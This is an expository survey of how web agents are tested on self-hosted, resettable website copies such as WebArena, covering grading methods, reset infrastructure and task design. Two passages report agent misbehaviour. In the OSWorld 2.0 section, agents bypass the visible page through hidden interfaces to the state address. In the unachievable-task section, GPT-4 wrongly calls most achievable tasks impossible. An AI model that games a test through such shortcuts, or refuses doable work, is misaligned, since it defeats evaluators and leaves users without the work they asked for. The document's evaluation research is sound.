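# Testing web agents on self-hosted copies of websites

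## Web agents and ways to grade them

A web agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by reading web pages and acting in a browser. A user asks it in ordinary language to find an old order, post to a forum or change a file in a code repository, and the agent clicks and types until it finishes or gives up. To measure how well agents work, researchers give them a fixed set of tasks and count the successes. They often run these tests on self-hosted sites, which are working websites, each with its own software and data, that the testers install on their own machines. A program checks whether the agent did the task, and the testers can reset the site to its exact starting state between runs.

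*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has become a standard test of this kind. It sets 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and the administration pages of an online store, with a map and an offline Wikipedia available. The paper's best agent, built on the language model GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. Those figures are now out of date, but the method is still used. *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and the best agent in its trials, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks.

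### The loop

Most web agents today consist of a language model with ordinary software around it. At each turn, the software gives the model the goal, the current page and some record of earlier actions. The model writes an action, the software performs it in the browser, and the cycle repeats with the resulting page. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, 2024) gives a minimal example. The prompt contains a task (enter "Enola" into the text field and press Submit), the page's code and a list of permitted actions. The model replies with two lines, one that fills element 14 with "Enola" and one that clicks element 15.

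The model can receive the page in several formats. HTML is the code of the page, which the browser turns into a tree of elements. It leaves little out, so it is long, and a page from a real website can easily contain a thousand elements. The accessibility tree is a reduced version that keeps the elements useful for displaying the page, each with its role (such as link or button), its text and a few properties. A screenshot preserves the layout and the images, but the model then has to work out where on the screen to click. WebArena offers all three formats. It can also number every element, so that an agent can press "Add to Cart" by writing "click" and the button's number, such as 1582, without using coordinates.

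An agent in WebArena can click, hover, type, press key combinations and scroll, as a person would with a keyboard and mouse. It can also open, close and switch tabs, go to an address, and move back and forward through the browsing history. The "stop" action ends the run, with or without an answer. If asked for the price of an HP fax machine while looking at a page that lists it, the agent should stop with the answer $279.49. If asked to delete a review, it should delete the review and stop. It doesn't need to give an answer, because the site shows whether the review was deleted. If the agent determines that the task is impossible on the site, it should stop with the answer "N/A".

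Agents don't always stop on their own, so testers set a step budget, the maximum number of actions an agent may take on a task. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30. They also ended a run early if the agent repeated one action more than three times on an unchanged page or produced three invalid actions in a row.

The loop has changed little since. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT 5.5 on 165 of the WebArena tasks with a budget of 15 or 25 steps. Their model, too, receives the instruction, the action history and a simplified version of the HTML, and must write one action. They added two prompts after every action. One compares what happened on the page with what the agent intended, and the other updates a written memory that goes into the next turn. The agent setup, which consists of the prompts, tools, page format, memory and retries, affects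 the result. With a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, the two additions raised the number of tasks passed from 23 to 31 without any change to the model.

### The formal description

Zhou and colleagues write the environment as E = ⟨S, A, O, T⟩. S is the set of possible states, where a state covers everything the site has stored at a given moment, such as orders, posts and settings, along with what the browser has open. A is the set of actions and O the set of observations, the pages as the agent receives them. T is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state:

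s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

The agent chooses the action a(t) based on the goal, the current observation and the history of its earlier actions and observations. It needs the history because an observation shows only a small part of the state. For example, a shop may hold 35 orders while the page shows ten. The standard name for this kind of problem, used by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *GUI-Libra*, is a partially observable Markov decision process.

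T is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. This makes comparison fair, because if two agents start from the same state and end up in different ones, the difference comes from their actions and not from the site. The same agent could still take a different route on a second attempt, because Zhou and colleagues ran their models at a setting that deliberately varies the output.

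A reward function r then scores the run using the full sequences of actions and states, because evidence of success can appear in either. For example, the agent gives an answer in its "stop" action, while a new order appears in a state. In the simplest and most common case, r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average of r over all tasks is the success rate.

ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an audited re-release of the benchmark, includes a task short enough to follow all the way through. The goal is "Open my todos page", and the site is a copy of GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. In the first state the user is logged in and the browser shows the start page. The observation is that page, which has a sidebar with an item called "To-Do List". The agent clicks it. T returns a second state, in which the browser is at an address ending in /dashboard/todos.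 The agent stops without an answer, r finds the right address in the record of the run, and the score is 1. (ServiceNow's version also requires the agent to report what kind of operation it performed and whether it succeeded.)

### Earlier ways of grading

Researchers wanted repeatable web tasks well before language models could do them. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate on real websites how to answer them. They stored the network traffic so that an approximation of each site would run offline. The longest-lasting part of this work is MiniWoB, a collection of small artificial pages, each 160 by 210 pixels, with a written goal such as ticking certain boxes. Most of the tasks return a single reward at the end, +1 for success and −1 for failure. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*,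 Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) extended MiniWoB into MiniWoB++ by adding longer tasks (up to twelve boxes to tick instead of six), goals that use synonyms of the page's labels, and forms whose layout changes from run to run. They defined the success rate as the percentage of test runs that end with +1.

MiniWoB++ already grades the outcome, regardless of the steps the agent took. Its weakness is that its pages are small, with 28 elements on average, and its tasks seldom require more than a few actions. It is still used as a quick test of basic skills. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports results on both MiniWoB++, which it labels "synthetic micro-tasks", and WebArena, which it labels "self-hosted web apps".

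Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built something much larger, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products taken from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping requests. An agent searches, opens product pages, picks options such as size and color, and buys. The purchase ends the run and triggers the reward:

r = r_type × (a + o + p) / (N_a + N_o + 1)

Here N_a is the number of attributes in the request and a is how many of them the purchased product has; N_o and o are the same for options; and p is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type reduces the reward when the product is clearly the wrong type. One request asks for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. It has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the color) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys a waterproof, soft-soled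 pair in red for 80 dollars gets 3/4. Each request was based on one particular product, but a different product that meets all the conditions earns the full reward, which is surely right. However, the formula only works because every task ends in a purchase, so it can't grade a task like merging two branches of code.

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) used saved pages instead of working sites so that they could cover varied tasks on real websites. They recorded people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 public websites and saved a snapshot of the page at each step. Each recorded step consists of an element and an operation on it (click, type or select). To grade an agent, testers show it a saved page and the recorded steps before it, then ask for the next action. They compare the agent's action with the recorded one but never run it. A step succeeds if both the element and the operation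 match, and a task succeeds only if every step does.

That criterion is very strict. The average record is 7.3 actions long, and an agent with an independent 0.9 probability of matching each step would match a whole seven-step record less than half the time. On the easiest of the three test sets, the model with the best step score in 2023 matched 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of whole tasks.

Action matching is too strict, because a mismatch often isn't a mistake. If the record for the to-do page shows a click on the sidebar, an agent that reaches the same page by going straight to its address fails the step. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports more ordinary cases from Mind2Web. When the record shows only typing into a text box, an agent that first clicks on the box, as most people would, is marked wrong. So is an agent that selects an element nested inside the recorded one, even when clicking either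 has the same effect. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat some equivalent elements on a page as the same, but a saved recording can't show where another route would have led.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) showed how much this matters by comparing action matching with live runs on 90 Mind2Web tasks. In the live runs, the agents worked on the public websites and a person judged whether they had succeeded. The paper introduces SeeAct, an agent that uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In the last row, a person helped SeeAct by identifying the element that the model meant.

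| Agent | Every step matches | One wrong step allowed | Live, judged by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct with human help | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

Matching ranks the agents in a different order from live testing, which is a more serious problem than underestimating them all equally. The small trained model beats both GPT-4 and unaided SeeAct on matching but loses to both on live sites, and allowing one wrong step in matching only widens its lead. This is probably because training on the recordings teaches a model the habits of the people who made them. The two tests also differ in other ways. The live agents could recover from their own errors, which a good test should reward, and the experimenters had to update or replace tasks that had gone out of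 date. Either difference seems unlikely to explain the jump from 3.3% to 37.8% on its own.

Action matching is useful mainly because it takes few resources and needs no running site. *OpenCUA* (2025) improves on it by listing several valid actions for each step in its test set, which covers desktop software as well as the web. The resulting step scores rise and fall with success in real runs, at least when those runs are limited to 15 steps. But someone has to think of the valid actions in advance. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that step scores predict real task success poorly during training when the record holds only one action per step.

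### Grading what the agent achieved

Execution-based evaluation instead lets the agent act on a working site and grades what its actions achieved, whatever sequence it used. MiniWoB++ does this for small pages and WebShop does it for purchases. WebArena extends it to varied tasks on full-size websites by giving each task a success check. This is a program that uses an answer, a page or a database to test whether the agent did what the user asked, so both routes to the to-do page now score 1.

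Such a check can be wrong in two ways. It can give a false negative, marking a completed task as failed. Gan and colleagues found agents that had given a correct answer in a format the check did not accept. It can also give a false positive, marking an uncompleted task as done. ServiceNow describes a task that asks for a piece of data, where the original check tested only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent that got there but never reported the data would pass.

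Almost all errors in action matching are false negatives, since an agent that reproduces every recorded step has very probably done the task. Execution-based evaluation can produce both false negatives and false positives, and these can offset each other in the score. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, and the check rejects six of those and accepts three failures, the score is 37, which is only three below the true count even though nine verdicts are wrong.

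To run an agent, testers have to choose between a site they control and a live public website. Zhou and colleagues chose sites they controlled because live sites change their content and block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, so agents tested months apart don't face the same task. A controlled site also allows tasks that would do harm on a live one. In the live runs with SeeAct, the experimenters left out every task that required a login, and a person watched to make sure that no agent placed an order.

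Self-hosted copies are less realistic than public sites, which have slow connections, server faults, redesigns and unexpected pop-ups. A copy on a stable network has hardly any of these. When *WAREX* introduced such faults into WebArena and two other benchmarks, the agents' success rates dropped significantly.

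## Building a copy of a website that can be reset

To copy a website for testing, a team needs software that behaves like the real site, data that makes the site look used, an account for the agent, and a way to undo whatever the agent does. WebArena's developers met these needs mostly with free software. Their choices made the benchmark realistic and easy to share, but also caused many of the problems later teams have had with it.

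### Choosing and filling the sites

Zhou and colleagues started from about 200 examples in their own browser histories. Each of them summarized the goals of different stretches of past browsing. They sorted the websites into types and kept the four most prominent: online shops, discussion forums, platforms for writing software together, and content management systems, which businesses use to edit their own sites. They built one site of each type. They added a map, a calculator and a scratchpad for notes, because people often use such tools in the middle of a task. They also included some reference works, such as the English Wikipedia and user manuals.

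The sample is small and comes entirely from the researchers, which probably explains why the four sites include a code-hosting platform but no email, banking or travel site.

For almost every site, the team installed an existing open-source program. The shop runs on Magento, Adobe's e-commerce platform, and the store administration pages are the ones built into Magento. The forum runs on Postmill, which is similar to Reddit. The GitLab copy runs GitLab itself, whose code is public. OpenStreetMap supplies the map, and Kiwix, a program for reading websites offline, serves Wikipedia. The team wrote only the calculator and the scratchpad. Agents therefore face the long menus, settings pages and error messages of mature software, which a small research team could hardly have written from scratch.

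The table shows what the sites contain. The task counts come from *Environment Maps* (2026), which ran agents on all 812 tasks in ServiceNow's re-release. The counts exclude the 48 tasks that need more than one site.

| Site | Software | Data | The agent's account | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Magento | about 90,000 products in over 300 categories | customer with over 35 orders in two years | 187 |
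| Store administration | Magento admin portal | Magento's official sample data | shop owner who can read and change everything | 182 |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories, over 1,000 accounts with contributions | maintainer of several popular projects | 180 |
| Forum | Postmill | 95 forums, 127,390 posts, 661,781 users | active poster and commenter | 106 |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | northeastern United States | none | 109 |
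| Encyclopedia | Kiwix | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 | none | – |

Most of the data comes from real websites. Some of the products come from the Amazon collection used in WebShop. For the forum, the team sampled from Reddit's 50 most popular communities and added others by hand, many of them about cities in the northeastern United States. The map covers only that region, to save storage, and the overlap lets an agent read about a place in the forum and then look it up on the map. For GitLab, the team took at least ten repositories in every programming language. They drew 80% of the repositories from the top 90% by number of stars (GitLab's equivalent of likes), favoring the most popular, and the rest from the bottom 10%, so that the site has little-known personal projects as well as famous ones.

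The sites don't share data. The shop and the administration portal both run Magento, but each has its own database and products, so an order the agent places in the shop never appears in the portal. In a task that spans several sites, the agent itself has to carry information from one to another.

### Accounts with a past

One WebArena task is the question "When was the last time I bought shampoo", which has an answer only if the user has past orders. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the agent an established account on each of the four main sites, with orders, posts or projects already in place. The account also determines what the agent is allowed to do. A shop owner can change every page of the administration portal, whereas an employee might be able to edit products but not customer records.

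The agent doesn't normally have to log in, because the testing software gives the browser a stored cookie, a small piece of data that lets a site recognize a returning user. The agent's instructions also point to a page that lists the account names and passwords, in case it needs them.

### One image per site

Docker is a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. An image is the stored package, and a container is a running copy made from it. WebArena has one image per site. Each image holds the site's code, database and all supporting software, so anyone who downloads the images gets the same sites with the same data.

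A running container doesn't alter its image. When an agent orders a bottle of shampoo, Docker stores the changed files in a separate layer that belongs to the container. A reset therefore takes four steps:

1. The tester stops the container.
2. The tester deletes it. Its layer disappears, and the order with it.
3. The tester starts a new container from the original image.
4. Once the site responds, the testing software logs the user in again.

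Zhou and colleagues report a time of a few seconds to one minute, depending on the site. The last step is easy to overlook. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) traces some odd behavior in published agent runs to software that failed to renew cookies and session data between tasks, which left agents in unexpected states.

Testers often reset the site once per agent rather than once per task. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which describes a common interface to many web benchmarks, requires resetting WebArena before evaluating each new agent. If testers reset only then, hundreds of tasks run one after another on the same containers.

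Many of those tasks only require finding information, such as the walking time between two places. Completing these read-only tasks doesn't change the stored data, so the tester can skip the reset after them, although an agent that gets lost while looking up an order may still change an address or buy something. Read-only tasks also need a clean site to start from, because their reference answers describe the original data. To save time, a tester can run them first and the tasks that change data afterward.

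### What a leftover order does

Suppose the imported data shows that the customer last bought shampoo on January 14, 2023, and this date is the reference answer to the question above. An earlier task in the same run tells the agent to buy a bottle of shampoo. A capable agent does so, and the shop stores a new order with today's date. When the question comes up, the agent opens the order history, finds the new order at the top and reports its date. This answer is correct for the current state of the site, but the success check compares it with January 14 and marks it wrong.

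A weaker agent fails to buy the shampoo. This leaves the history unchanged, so the agent can answer the later question correctly. Each agent passes one of the two tasks, so they get the same score.

Changes left by an earlier attempt can also help an agent. One WebArena task is to post a question about whether a visitor needs a car in New York City, and the check examines the user's latest post. If an earlier attempt left that post on the forum, a second agent could pass without posting anything. Another task is to delete the reviews written by a certain scammer. After one agent succeeds, the next has nothing left to delete.

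These collisions are worst in training, where a model attempts the same task many times. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) trains a model by comparing a group of attempts at one task, and notes that attempts running at the same time on one container contaminate each other. The model would then learn from rewards that depend partly on what the other attempts did.

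Resetting after every task solves the problem but takes time. *Let's Think in Two Steps* reports that a full run of VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with 910 tasks, many of which involve images, took 68 hours without the resets and 90.5 hours with them. This increase of a third gives testers a reason to skip resets that they need. Zhou and colleagues had expected resets to add little compared with the model's running time.

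In the same work, the testing software was then rewritten to use five separate copies of the sites, with resets by default. The new run took 12 hours and 13 minutes, which is more than seven times as fast as the earlier run with resets. Five copies alone wouldn't explain that speedup, so the rewriting must have removed other delays too.

### Cheaper resets

Docker is slow at this job partly because it stores changes as whole files. When a site changes one entry in a database file of several gigabytes, Docker first copies the entire file into the container's layer. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces Docker with Incus, another container program, and uses a file system that copies only the changed blocks within a file. Incus can run the existing WebArena images without modification. It can also copy a running container, so a tester can save a state in the middle of a task and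 return to it.

For WebArena's shop, storage per copy fell from 6.78 GiB to 28 MiB and launch time from 9.0 to 1.8 seconds. Each copy still needed about 1.7 GiB of memory because it runs the full shop software. Lu and colleagues say the design allows more than 200 copies on one machine, and in one place they mention thousands. Their test machine had 1,024 GiB of memory, enough for about 600 shops at 1.7 GiB each, so thousands seems too optimistic for this site.

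### Other ways to build and restore a site

WebArena's approach requires software that testers can legally download and run, and much workplace software isn't available that way. Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) built *WorkArena* on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use to handle IT requests, staff records and equipment orders. Testers connect to a "personal developer instance", a real copy of the product that ServiceNow hosts in the cloud and offers for free. The pages are as complicated as those that employees see. Even after basic cleaning, the code for one page can take up between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

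The testers can't restore such an instance from an image of their own. Instead, WorkArena++, the extended version by Boisvert and colleagues, uses an installer to give every instance the same settings, page layouts and help articles. Each task then runs in a new user account, which the software deletes afterwards. If an agent hides a column in a list, for example, the change disappears with the account and the next agent sees the normal list. Separate accounts also allow many agents to work on one instance at the same time.

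ServiceNow can still update the product at any time, and an update may break a task. Every WorkArena task therefore comes with a script that completes it automatically. After an update, testers can run all the scripts and repair the tasks whose scripts fail.

*SCUBA* (2025) uses Salesforce, a platform for managing customer relations, which is harder to reset. To restore a test account completely, testers would have to create a new one, which takes too much effort to do for every run. Instead, they compare the account with its original state after each task and undo the differences, using their knowledge of which settings the task should affect. If an agent changes something they didn't anticipate, that change may remain after the reset.

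Commercial consumer sites don't usually offer test copies, so some teams write replicas. *REAL* (2025) contains replicas of 11 widely used websites, including shopping, travel and email services, with 112 tasks. Its developers control every line of code, so they can make the sites behave identically each time. But a replica contains only the features its developers chose to write, while Magento includes hundreds of functions that no WebArena task uses but that an agent can still get lost in. According to *TimeWarp* (2026), REAL's Docker images were not publicly available in March 2026, so other researchers could not modify them.

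*TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Xu, Song and colleagues, again uses open-source software, but sets it up as the internal network of one fictional software company. Agents work with GitLab, a file-sharing service, a project planner and a chat server, and the data on these sites is connected. In the chat, a language model plays the agent's colleagues. This makes the tasks more like office work, but resetting the sites can't guarantee that a simulated colleague will word an answer the same way each time.

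### State as a document

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long tasks in a desktop environment, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from several sources. It has 31 self-hosted websites, including email, banking and travel services, which WebArena lacks. The developers gave most of the sites invented names, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't open the real Gmail by mistake.

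These sites share a framework that replaces the container reset with a much lighter one. Each site stores all of a user's data in a single document in JSON, a text format that people and programs can read. To start a task, a program writes the starting document to the site through a special address, /api/state. The agent then uses the site in the browser like any visitor. At the end, the grading program reads and scores the final document and any files the agent uploaded. A reset replaces the document and removes the files while the site keeps running.

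The framework also keeps each user's data separate. Each browser has a cookie with a user number, and the site loads and saves only the document that belongs to that number. Several agents can therefore use one running site without seeing each other's changes, whereas WebArena needs a separate container for each agent.

Each task can also have its own starting state. In WebArena, all shop tasks start with the same customer and orders, but in OSWorld 2.0 a task writer can open a management page, put three particular emails in the inbox and save the result as the starting state. To test whether the agent notices a change in its instructions, testers can add a message while it is working.

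The method requires sites written for the purpose, since Magento doesn't store its data in a single document. It also makes the state available at an ordinary web address, and agents sometimes bypass the visible page when a shortcut exists. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs, GPT-5.5 used hidden programming interfaces in 6 of the 108 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. Testers therefore have to block agents from the state address or monitor whether they use it.

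### What still varies between runs

A perfect reset guarantees that the site's stored data is the same at the start of every run. Several other things can still differ.

Testers need to be able to obtain a site's data, which can be large. WebArena's Wikipedia takes up 89 GB. *TimeWarp*, which tests agents on six versions of each of its sites, built its own smaller sites, partly because six copies of that Wikipedia would have needed about half a terabyte. In February 2026, ServiceNow released new images for WebArena that are up to 92% smaller than the originals, and combined the map's five containers into one. But the new Wikipedia and map images don't include their data, which testers have to download separately.

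*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used ServiceNow's version of the benchmark but dropped 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data could not be downloaded. Its best agent completed 67.9% of the remaining 789 tasks. On the full set, it would have scored between 66.0% and 68.8%, depending on how many of the 23 it completed. That range is small, but it could change the order of two agents with similar scores.

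Differences between versions affect scores more. ServiceNow also fixed known faults in several sites, so the same agent may score differently on the new images than on the old ones. On VisualWebArena, *Let's Think in Two Steps* found that a round of repairs raised one agent's success rate from 41% to 47% without any change to the model. Some of the repairs were to the tasks and checks, and others were to the environment itself. In the original, for example, agents could not reliably choose an option from a dropdown menu by clicking.

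OSWorld 2.0 publishes numbered releases, each listing the exact versions of the tasks, website code, testing software and operating system image. When the developers correct something, they publish a new release and leave the old one unchanged, and they consider results comparable only within one release. This is surely the right policy, though it can't cover everything, because agents may also search the open web.

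A reset doesn't restore the original date, because a container takes its time from the machine that runs it. A shop whose latest orders are from 2023 will still show today's date, so the correct answer to "How many orders did I place last month?" changes from several to none. Task authors can prevent this by naming the month. Time zones cause smaller errors of the same kind, and *Let's Think in Two Steps* repaired some checks that handled them wrongly.

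The copied software also keeps its own protections. Forum programs such as Postmill limit how often one account may post, to prevent spam. An agent that does several posting tasks from one account can reach that limit and fail a task it would have completed an hour later. A fast agent is more likely to reach the limit than a slow one. Resetting the forum between posting tasks should help, because the new container has no record of the recent posts.

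Even with identical data, an agent may see a different page depending on when the testing software captures it, because many websites load part of their content after the page appears. Lu and colleagues point out that testing software often waits a fixed time after each action, so on a slow machine the agent may receive a half-finished page and act on it. Their own software waits until the page has made no network requests for a set period, such as half a second. They also changed the page format and added cues about which elements are clickable. With these changes, GPT-4o's success rate on a small set of GitLab tasks rose from 10.0% in earlier published tests to 43.3%, while OpenAI's o3 stayed at 46.7%. It isn't clear how much of GPT-4o's gain came from the waiting.

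Slow machines are mostly a problem when testers run many tasks at once. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* gave each attempt its own Incus containers for the four sites that agents can change. This stopped attempts from contaminating each other, but requests to the sites still often timed out, and restarting failed containers took a considerable part of the time. Testers who don't notice a timeout will count it as the agent's failure.

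Most evaluations run only a few tasks at a time. A packaged version of ServiceNow's benchmark in the AI Alliance's registry allows at most four. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) used five complete sets of the sites to run five tasks at once. To measure speed, it used a single set and ran one task at a time, so that tasks would not compete for the processor.

That measurement also gives an idea of the hardware that hosting needs. One set of sites ran on a rented Google Cloud machine with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and no graphics processor, since the language models ran on their providers' computers. Lu and colleagues used a much larger machine for their tests, with 128 virtual processors and 1,024 GiB of memory, because they wanted to train models on hundreds of copies. An ordinary evaluation needs only a modest machine, and the greater burden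 is the staff time needed to install the sites, reset them properly and find out why a run went wrong.

That last job can be difficult even with a carefully built environment. OSWorld 2.0 used GPT-5.5 to label the runs of four models, and people then verified the labels. For each model, 33 to 46 of the 108 runs were labeled as having a plausible mismatch between what the agent did and what the environment or the scoring program recorded. The label covers faulty scoring as well as failed resets, expired sessions and missing files, so the sites themselves account for only some of the mismatches.

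## Writing the tasks

Self-hosted sites need tasks before they can be used to test agents. Each WebArena task has an instruction, a starting page and a success check. The instruction should resemble a real user's request, but a program must be able to check whether the agent carried it out. These aims often conflict because real users tend to be vague.

### From a template to several tasks

Zhou and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves. They first spent a few minutes exploring the sites, and could get ideas from a list of examples or from ChatGPT. Under their guidelines, a task had to take more than one or two actions, so "post a greeting message on science subreddit" was acceptable but "click the science subreddit" was not. (A subreddit is a forum on Reddit.) Writers were also supposed to make common requests less obvious by adding a constraint, and to turn each request into a task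 template, a sentence with blanks that the writer can fill in several ways.

One template started from the idea of creating an account, which is too ordinary on its own. With a constraint, it became "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one". The writer then replaced the site names with blanks:

create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one

Filling the blanks with Reddit and GitLab gives the original task, in which the agent has to look up the user's GitLab profile and complete the forum's registration form. Filling them with GitLab and OneStopShopping, the shop, gives a task in which the agent has to find the details in the shop's account pages and complete GitLab's registration form. The plan is the same, but the pages and the data differ, so each version needs its own success check.

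The team wrote 241 templates and filled them in to make 812 tasks, about 3.4 per template. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025) instead gives 190 templates for the same 812 tasks.

Tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" requires the agent to make its own copy of one code repository, while "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, requires it to do so many times. Among 61 templates on which the GPT models had some success, GPT-4 completed every version of only four. The extra versions therefore add information, though less than the same number of unrelated tasks would. *WebArena-Pro* instead uses a separate template for each of its 300 tasks, which gives more variety but requires more writing.

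### Three types of task

Zhou and colleagues divide the tasks into three types:

- **Finding information.** The agent must give an answer in words or numbers, such as the date of the user's last shampoo order. Unlike general knowledge questions, these usually depend on the user's own account or on several pages.
- **Reaching a page.** One task is "Checkout merge requests assigned to me". A merge request is a proposal to add changes to a project's code, and the agent should end on the page that lists the user's.
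- **Changing content or settings.** The agent buys a product, edits a file or adjusts privacy settings, for example.

Each task of the first type needs a reference answer, which the authors and one outside annotator recorded. Two people answered each question, and a third decided when they disagreed. For the other two types, three authors proficient in JavaScript wrote programs to check the result. The annotators had to carry out each task in full and inspect the pages along the way.

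Having two people answer each question catches one person's slip, but not a misreading that both share. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 229 of WebArena's 684 non-map tasks. Three different agents had failed all 229. The review found annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, in 75 tasks, or 11% of the 684, and there may be more among the tasks they didn't review.

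Better wording prevents some of these errors. One instruction in ServiceNow's audited version is "Get the monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023". It names the exact months instead of relying on today's date, and the reference answer gives a count for each of the five months. The agent still has to decide which orders count as successful.

### Unachievable tasks

People sometimes ask for things a site can't provide, because the information is missing, the user lacks permission, or the site has no such function. WebArena includes some such unachievable tasks to test whether agents notice. One is "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop", a number that appears nowhere on the site. The correct response is "N/A" or something equivalent.

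The WebArena paper doesn't give the number of unachievable tasks, but its results imply that there are 36. Every success rate it reports for agents on these tasks is a multiple of 1/36, and a count of 36 also fits the overall rates. For example, GPT-4 in one setting passed 77.78% of the unachievable tasks (28 of 36) and 8.63% of the others (67 of 776). The total is 95 of 812, which matches the reported overall rate of 11.70%.

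An agent that immediately answered "N/A" to everything would pass these 36 unachievable tasks and score 4.4%, assuming no other task's check accepts that answer by mistake. The weakest agent in the 2023 paper, which used Google's TEXT-BISON-001, passed 41 tasks (5.05%), only five more. A very low overall score on WebArena is therefore almost meaningless unless testers report the unachievable tasks separately.

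The same results show how much one sentence in the prompt can matter. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without a hint to answer "N/A" if they believed the task was impossible. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks. All the models in the table wrote out their reasoning before each action.

| Agent | Hint | Achievable tasks passed (of 776) | Unachievable tasks passed (of 36) | Overall |
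|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "N/A" | – | 0 | 36 | 4.4% |
| TEXT-BISON-001 | yes | 31 | 10 | 5.05% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |
| GPT-4 | yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 | no | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |

With the hint, GPT-4 wrongly called 54.9% of the achievable tasks impossible. Without it, GPT-4 passed 12 fewer unachievable tasks but 34 more achievable ones, which gave it the best score in the paper. GPT-3.5's score fell without the hint, because it passed 18 fewer unachievable tasks and no more achievable ones.

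GPT-4's 28 out of 36 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that declared tasks impossible at random 54.9% of the time would get about 20 right. These old models' scores are not evidence about current ones, but a tendency to give up can still look like good judgment on any benchmark that accepts a bare "N/A".

Later benchmarks therefore require more. In *VisualWebArena*, by Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), 46 of the 910 tasks are unachievable, and the agent must say why. A language model compares the agent's reason with the recorded one. In *WorkArena++*, the office benchmark by Boisvert and colleagues, 104 of the 682 tasks are unachievable. For some of them the agent only has to declare the task infeasible, and for others it must also explain why, for example by naming the form field that doesn't exist. ServiceNow replaced WebArena's "N/A" with separate codes for different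 causes, such as a missing item or a lack of permission.

It is harder to be sure that a task is impossible than that it is possible, because one successful run settles the question and failed runs don't. Miyai and colleagues describe a WebArena task to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that this is impossible, since the shop can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating, which no other product could beat, but the check marked the agent wrong.

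*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to create infeasible tasks for agents that work with a fixed set of software tools. Several agents attempt an ordinary task, and the researchers find the tools that every successful run used. They then remove those tools, which should make the task infeasible. This is more reliable than a writer's guess, though the task might still be possible by a route that none of the agents took.

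Tasks can also be impossible by accident. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced *WebArena-Lite*, the smaller set of 165 WebArena tasks, and repaired 30 of them by hand. It looked for faults such as wrong reference answers and site bugs that made a task impossible.

### The human baseline

To find out how well people do, Zhou and colleagues took one task from each of 170 templates and gave them to five graduate students in computer science. The students received largely the same guidelines as the agents. They completed 133 tasks, or 78.24%, and averaged 110 seconds per task. They completed 74.68% of the information-seeking tasks and 81.32% of the other types.

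In half of the 37 failures, the student misunderstood the task or didn't finish it. For example, a student might give the distance when the task asked for the travel time, give a customer's name but not the email address, or fill in only part of a product's details. The other half were more serious errors.

The human score is good evidence that most of the tasks are clear and doable, and a rough measure of what a capable person achieves at a normal pace. With 170 tasks, chance alone could move it by about six percentage points either way. The students also recognized every unachievable task, but judging by the reported rates, their sample contained only seven.

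The 78% human success rate on WebArena is not an upper limit for agents, because people can fail tasks that are possible, for example by forgetting an email address. The rate is therefore not evidence for the claim in *WebATLAS* (2025) that many of the tasks are impossible. Some WebArena tasks are faulty, but the evidence for that comes from reviewing the tasks themselves.

It also doesn't describe the average web user, who may not know what a merge request is. Zhou and colleagues chose tasks whose results are easy to imagine, even if carrying them out takes specialist knowledge. Agents now score nearly as high as the students. The best score on the leaderboard of Steel.dev, a company that provides browser software for agents, is 74.3%. But an agent with the same score as the students may fail on quite different tasks.

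### Pictures, office work and chores

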